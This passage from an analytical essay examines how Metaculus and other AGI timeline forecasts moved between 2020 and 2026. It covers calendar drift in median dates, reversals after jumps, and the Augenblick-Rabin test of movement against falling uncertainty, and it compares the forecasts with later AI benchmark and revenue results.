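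The forecast data are also in some doubt. The September 2025 version gives the general AI median at the end of 2024 as August 2033, 19 months later than the date on the question's own page that December. Andrews and Farboodi can't have taken the figure from the following winter's listing, because their paper predates it. Their weak AGI median for the end of 2024, March 2027, is also about three months later than the date on that question's page.

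Metaculus may calculate its downloadable history differently from the number it displays, but nobody seems to have explained the gap. On the displayed figures, the median forecast for general AI moved about two years later during 2025. Measured from August 2033 instead, it would have moved only three months later by January 2026. Two series that differ this much over a year could easily move in opposite directions over six weeks, which could affect the labels.

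Random labeling errors would make the two groups of releases look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain why yields fell mainly around faster releases. A shared cause is a more serious alternative, because a few weeks of excited news coverage could bring optimistic forecasters to Metaculus and change what investors buy, even if neither forecasters nor investors learned much about AI from the new model itself.

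## Whether the jumps lasted

A reversal is a later move that undoes part or all of a jump. Regular reversals mean that forecasters overreact. Suppose forecasters raise their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 from 60% to 70% after a release. If jumps of that size lose four points on average over the next three months, the forecasters should have stopped at 66%. If ten-point jumps usually grew to 14 points instead, forecasters would be responding too slowly. When forecasters use all the information they have, nobody can predict from past changes whether the next one will be up or down on average.

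That rule applies to averages, so one reversal is weak evidence that forecasters made a mistake. They can respond correctly to an impressive model in March and then correctly reverse that change after a disappointing one in August.

### Dates that move with the calendar

A median date can move later without any news about AI. For example, a forecaster might think AGI arrives at a constant rate of 10% a year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is then e^(−0.1t), which reaches one half when t is ln 2/0.1, or 6.9 years. If AGI still hasn't arrived after a year, the median is again 6.9 years away, so the median date has moved a year later even though the forecaster's view of AI hasn't changed.

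This drift can look like a reversal. At the start of 2026, the forecaster's median is December 2032. After a release, they raise their estimate of the rate to 12%, which cuts the wait to 5.8 years and moves the median to October 2031. If nothing else happens for 14 months, the median is back in December 2032 by the end of February 2027. A chart of the dates then shows the jump disappearing, although the forecaster still believes in the higher rate.

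Measuring the years remaining avoids the problem, because the wait falls from 6.9 years to 5.8 and stays there. The probability of AGI by a fixed date also helps, because it has no drift on average. For the start of 2036, it rises from 63% to 70% at the release, then slips to 65% over the 14 quiet months because less time is left. But at the release, the forecaster also saw a 13% chance that AGI would arrive in those months, which would have taken the probability to 100%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 70%.

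Most forecasters don't believe in a constant rate, so their medians can drift by more or less than a year per year. If a forecaster gave probability q to AGI arriving in a period that then passes without it, the new median is the date at which the old distribution reached 50% plus q/2. A forecaster who gave the past year 2%, and gives each year around the median 10%, moves the median about five weeks later. One who gave the past year 10%, and gives each year around the median 3%, moves it 20 months later. Years remaining can also mislead. If a forecaster is nearly sure that AGI will arrive in 2032, the number of years remaining falls by one every year, even without evidence that AGI will come sooner.

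The weak AGI question is an almost pure case of drift. Anthony's page showed a median of December 11, 2026 just before Christmas 2024, and October 17, 2027 at the end of October 2025. The median moved ten months later in ten months, so the expected wait was about two years both times. The later date therefore doesn't mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

### Which jumps lasted

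The median forecast for weak AGI moved 15 years later, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, undoing five-sixths of its fall in 2020. This is the largest reversal on record for any of the three questions. Only 14 months passed during the rise, so the passage of time explains little of it. But the question was new, and its small, changing group of forecasters may explain much of both the fall and the rise. The fall was also not clearly a mistake, since 2032 looks more plausible today than 2047.

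The shift toward earlier dates in 2022 and early 2023 lasted. In about a year, the general AI median moved nearly 26 years earlier, to October 2031. The latest date in any reading since then is November 2033, about two years later. The weak AGI median moved almost 17 years earlier, and in the more than three years since, it has moved back by less than two years.

That fall also came in several steps. After the first drop in April 2022, there were further drops in June, in October and the following spring. This suggests that forecasters responded too slowly at first, perhaps because many of them had not updated their old forecasts. But each drop also followed new models, and forecasters couldn't be expected to react to Stable Diffusion or GPT-4 before seeing them.

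The early 2025 jump did not last. The table adds two measures to the median dates for general AI. The last column is calculated as if probability were spread evenly between the published quartiles.

| Reading | Median date | Years remaining | Chance before 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 | 50% |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | About 5 | 55% |
| August 9, 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 | 47% |
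| October 30, 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | 42% |
| July 26 or October 26, 2026 | November 2030 | 4.0 to 4.3 | 55% |

The forecast wait for general AI fell by nearly two years but was back to its old length by August. The passage of time therefore explains only part of the reversal. In early 2025, Metaculus users put a 25% chance on general AI arriving before October 10, 2026. If 10 of those 25 percentage points covered the months up to January 2026, the fact that general AI had not arrived by then would alone have moved the median about 19 months later, out of a total change of 43 months. The 19-month estimate is probably a little high, because it assumes that probability is spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile, and forecasters tend to put more of it just after the median.

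The swings look much smaller in the last column. Between early 2025 and the end of October, the median moved 38 months later, but the chance of general AI before 2032 fell by only 13 percentage points. If forecasters had given general AI a 5% to 10% chance of arriving in those months, two to five of the 13 points came from the months passing without it.

The shift to later dates in 2025 did not last either. The median was November 2033 in January 2026, April 2033 in Longterm Wiki's copy from February 26, and September 2032 in its copy from March 15, so the median had started moving earlier by late February.

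By December 5, 2026, the median was April 2030, within a month of where it had been in early 2025. Because nearly two years had passed, that date was now 3.4 years away instead of about five. It is too early to know whether this drop will last.

Ten readings of the general AI median between December 2024 and December 2026 have a usable date and month. They give nine changes, and six of the last eight went in the same direction as the change before. Coin tosses would produce six or more matches out of eight about 14% of the time. This is weak evidence of a slow response, and the weighting formula could produce the same pattern because users return to a question gradually after news. The two reversals stand out partly because they are easy to find afterwards, since any series that wanders has a lowest point and the next reading is always higher.

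### The extrapolations of March 2023

A commenter on Chris_Leong's March 2023 post plotted the forecast date for general AI against the day of the forecast and fitted a straight line. The forecast date was getting 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed. Extending the line, the commenter found that the forecast date and the current date would meet on October 9, 2025. An earlier download of the data had given a rate of 6.5 years per year and a meeting date about four months sooner.

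Another calculation, using only the forecasts from 2022 onward, gave a slope of 16 years per year and an AGI date of October 31, 2023.

If the wait is w years and the forecast date moves earlier by b years each year, the gap between the forecast date and the present shrinks by 1 + b years each year and closes after w/(1 + b) years. With the wait of about ten years that Chris_Leong reported and a slope of 16, that takes 10/17 of a year, or about seven months. The first line fits the data much worse. Its slope and meeting point imply a median of about 2040 in March 2023, about seven years later than the actual median, because a single straight line can't fit dates that rose through 2021 and then dropped.

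One commenter warned that the choice of model can predetermine the conclusion, and said the same data could also be described as one very steep change in early 2022 followed by a slow, noisy decline. By the same formula, a decline of 0.2 years per year would have put AGI in 2031 rather than 2023 or 2025.

If the trend had been reliable, forecasters should have acted on it at once. Someone who is confident in March that the community will forecast 2025 by next summer should enter 2025 right away instead of 2032. If everyone did this, the forecast would move in a single jump. A trend that continues for long therefore means that forecasters are ignoring something they could know.

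In this case they were right to ignore it, because the slope flattened almost as soon as people had drawn the lines. At the start of 2024, two months after the earlier of the two predicted dates, the general AI median was January 2031. Three weeks after the later date, it was June 2033. The 2022 slope had come from a few large revisions, and there was no reason to expect revisions that large every year.

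### Comparing movement with uncertainty

To check whether each jump reversed, one must choose how long to wait. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposed a test that avoids this choice, based on the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something and therefore becoming more certain.

For a yes-or-no question with probability p, uncertainty here means p(1 − p). It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

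For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

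The proof takes one line. For a single step from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

A good forecaster's next change averages zero whatever p is, so the right-hand side averages zero too. If the right-hand side is positive on average, probabilities above 50% tend to fall and those below 50% tend to rise. Excess movement is thus a tendency to drift back toward 50%, which is related to reversal but not identical. A forecaster who jumps too far from 50% after each release and later retreats will show excess movement. One who jumps from 30% to 50% and then returns to 30% is also overreacting, but the test would count only the jump to 50%.

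The parity question is a natural one to try because its forecast is already a probability. It was 60% in 2022, above 95% by autumn 2023, 97.5% on Anthony's page around October 2024, and 96% on Anthony's page in November 2025. Taking the second figure as exactly 95%:

| Period | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 95% | 0.1225 | 0.1925 |
| 95% to 97.5% | 0.0006 | 0.0231 |
| 97.5% to 96% | 0.0002 | −0.0140 |
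| Total | 0.1233 | 0.2016 |

Forecasters became much more certain with less movement than expected, which would suggest underreaction if the figures were complete. But the figures leave out every rise and fall between readings. About 31 extra moves of five points each would make up the difference of 0.078, and some of those may have occurred. Augenblick and Rabin also point out that too little movement on a single question can never show that forecasters were irrational, because correct updating can produce a smooth path toward certainty.

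Using the community prediction poses another problem, because the measured uncertainty depends on how the forecasts are combined. Around October 2024, the mean forecast on the parity question was 83.2%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.14, while the median gives only 0.024. The theorem applies to one person who updates correctly, and the median of many such people need not follow it, especially when new forecasters keep joining.

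Too much movement on a single question can count against forecasters, but only in extreme cases. If a forecast starts at 50%, total movement must exceed 2.07 to reject rational updating at the usual 5% level under the tightest bound that Augenblick and Rabin report. That would take about 52 swings of 20 points. Their simulations suggest that the true threshold is about 1.31, or 33 such swings. The forecast chance of general AI before 2032 started at 50% in December 2024, and the changes in the earlier table add up to a movement of 0.028. Uncertainty fell by only 0.002 over the same period. Forecasters changed their minds several times and ended up about as uncertain as they began, but the total movement was far too small to prove a mistake.

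A chart of dates can't show whether forecasters updated correctly, because any sequence of expected values is compatible with correct updating if people don't report the whole distribution. A value that goes from 0.01 to 0.99 and back many times is very suspicious if the possible outcomes are zero and one, but ordinary if they run from −1,000 to 1,000. The general AI question accepts dates up to the end of 2199. Moves of two or three years are small compared with the middle half of the distribution, which was 14 years wide in August 2025, according to Metaculus.

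### Excess movement on Metaculus

Data from March 2023 cover 5,335 Metaculus questions over the second half of the time each had been open. Average movement was 0.0238 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0191, so the community prediction moved about 25% more than it should have. On the 199 questions about AI, the figures were 0.0219 and 0.0144, so it moved about 52% more than it should have.

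Neither excess was statistically significant, with average p-values above 0.4. But averaging p-values across questions is a poor way to detect a small bias that all the questions share, so the result doesn't rule out excess movement in the community prediction. The data also mix yes-or-no questions with questions about dates and quantities, rescaled to run from zero to one, and the theorem doesn't cover medians on the date and quantity questions. Among 33 resolved AI questions, those with more excess movement tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.36 that was just statistically significant.

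An excess of 25% would not be unusual for people. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that movement in their forecasts exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. In large sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once very rapid price changes were removed. Betfair's sports bets pay out within hours or days, so this result is weak evidence about thinly traded contracts on AGI.

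*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, their forecasts should partly reverse after the jump that follows a minor release, and keep moving in the same direction after the jump that follows a real breakthrough.

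The record fits this fairly well, since the changes of 2022 continued and those of early 2025 reversed. But hindsight makes it easy to call the 2022 evidence strong, and Scott Alexander did not find it unusually strong at the time. A fair test would need people to rate the strength of the evidence from each release before seeing what forecasters did next.

### Forecasts against later progress

When a forecast jumps and later reverses, either the jump or the reversal may have been the mistake. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but many narrower forecasts about AI have resolved.

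Metaculus staff scored the community prediction on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and got an average Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. The community did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities, scoring 0.096 against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. That score is the average Brier score over all the yes-or-no questions of the form "will the answer be below x?" The forecasts were therefore informative, though most of the questions were far narrower than the ones about AGI.

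The direction of the errors matters more for judging the jumps. Todd, who in October 2026 found that most groups had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, gave several figures:

- Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
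- Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July.
- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

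Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too soon rather than too late, though not by much. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Todd attributes the slow forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would continue at the faster pace or return to the old one. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two, and the faster pace continued. Metaculus users who moved their dates later in the 2025 reversal may also have expected a return to the old pace.

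Forecasts from January 2026 were also too slow. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post, scored ten predictions on August 13 and judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than its writer had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of schedule, and AI had already beaten two Pokémon games. Progress in logistics was about on schedule, and no AI had come close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. The writer noted that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme outcomes.

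Some groups' forecasts kept up with AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for three other benchmarks were close or fairly close, but the forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 20 points too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Judging forecasters by benchmark scores alone may therefore make them look more cautious than they are.

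One Metaculus question allows a more direct check on the shift to later dates in 2025. *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), which is about forecasting on the site itself, had a median of August 2030 in December 2024. By November 2025, the median had moved 17 months later, to January 2032.

Results since then make January 2032 look late. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie. The bots are still not ahead, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

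Forecasters had a sensible reason to choose later dates. The bots had trailed by only 9 points at the end of 2024, so they had lost ground for two quarters in a row. A forecaster who followed the results closely would have moved the median later in mid-2025 and earlier in 2026, and been right to do both. The same could be true of the general AI question, where the evidence about reasoning models looked weaker in late 2025 than before or after.

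The weak AGI question is the closest thing to a test of the large shift toward earlier dates in 2022 and 2023. By Ethan Mollick's count, AI had met three of the question's four tests by February 2026, though not with a single system. At that rate of progress, the March 2022 median of October 2042 was far too late, and forecasters were right to abandon it. It is harder to say whether they moved too far. The Metaculus median was January 2026 in spring 2023, April 2026 at the start of 2024, and October 18, 2025 when the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. All three dates passed with the Metaculus question still open.

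The remaining test is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. One trader in the Manifold market bet on No specifically because of the game and the requirement for one unified system. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a trial of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, concluded that the agent had met the original purpose of the game requirement but struggled with the exact challenge. Forecasters who chose 2025 or 2026 may have been about right on the pace of AI but too optimistic about how soon anyone would build a system to explore all 24 rooms.
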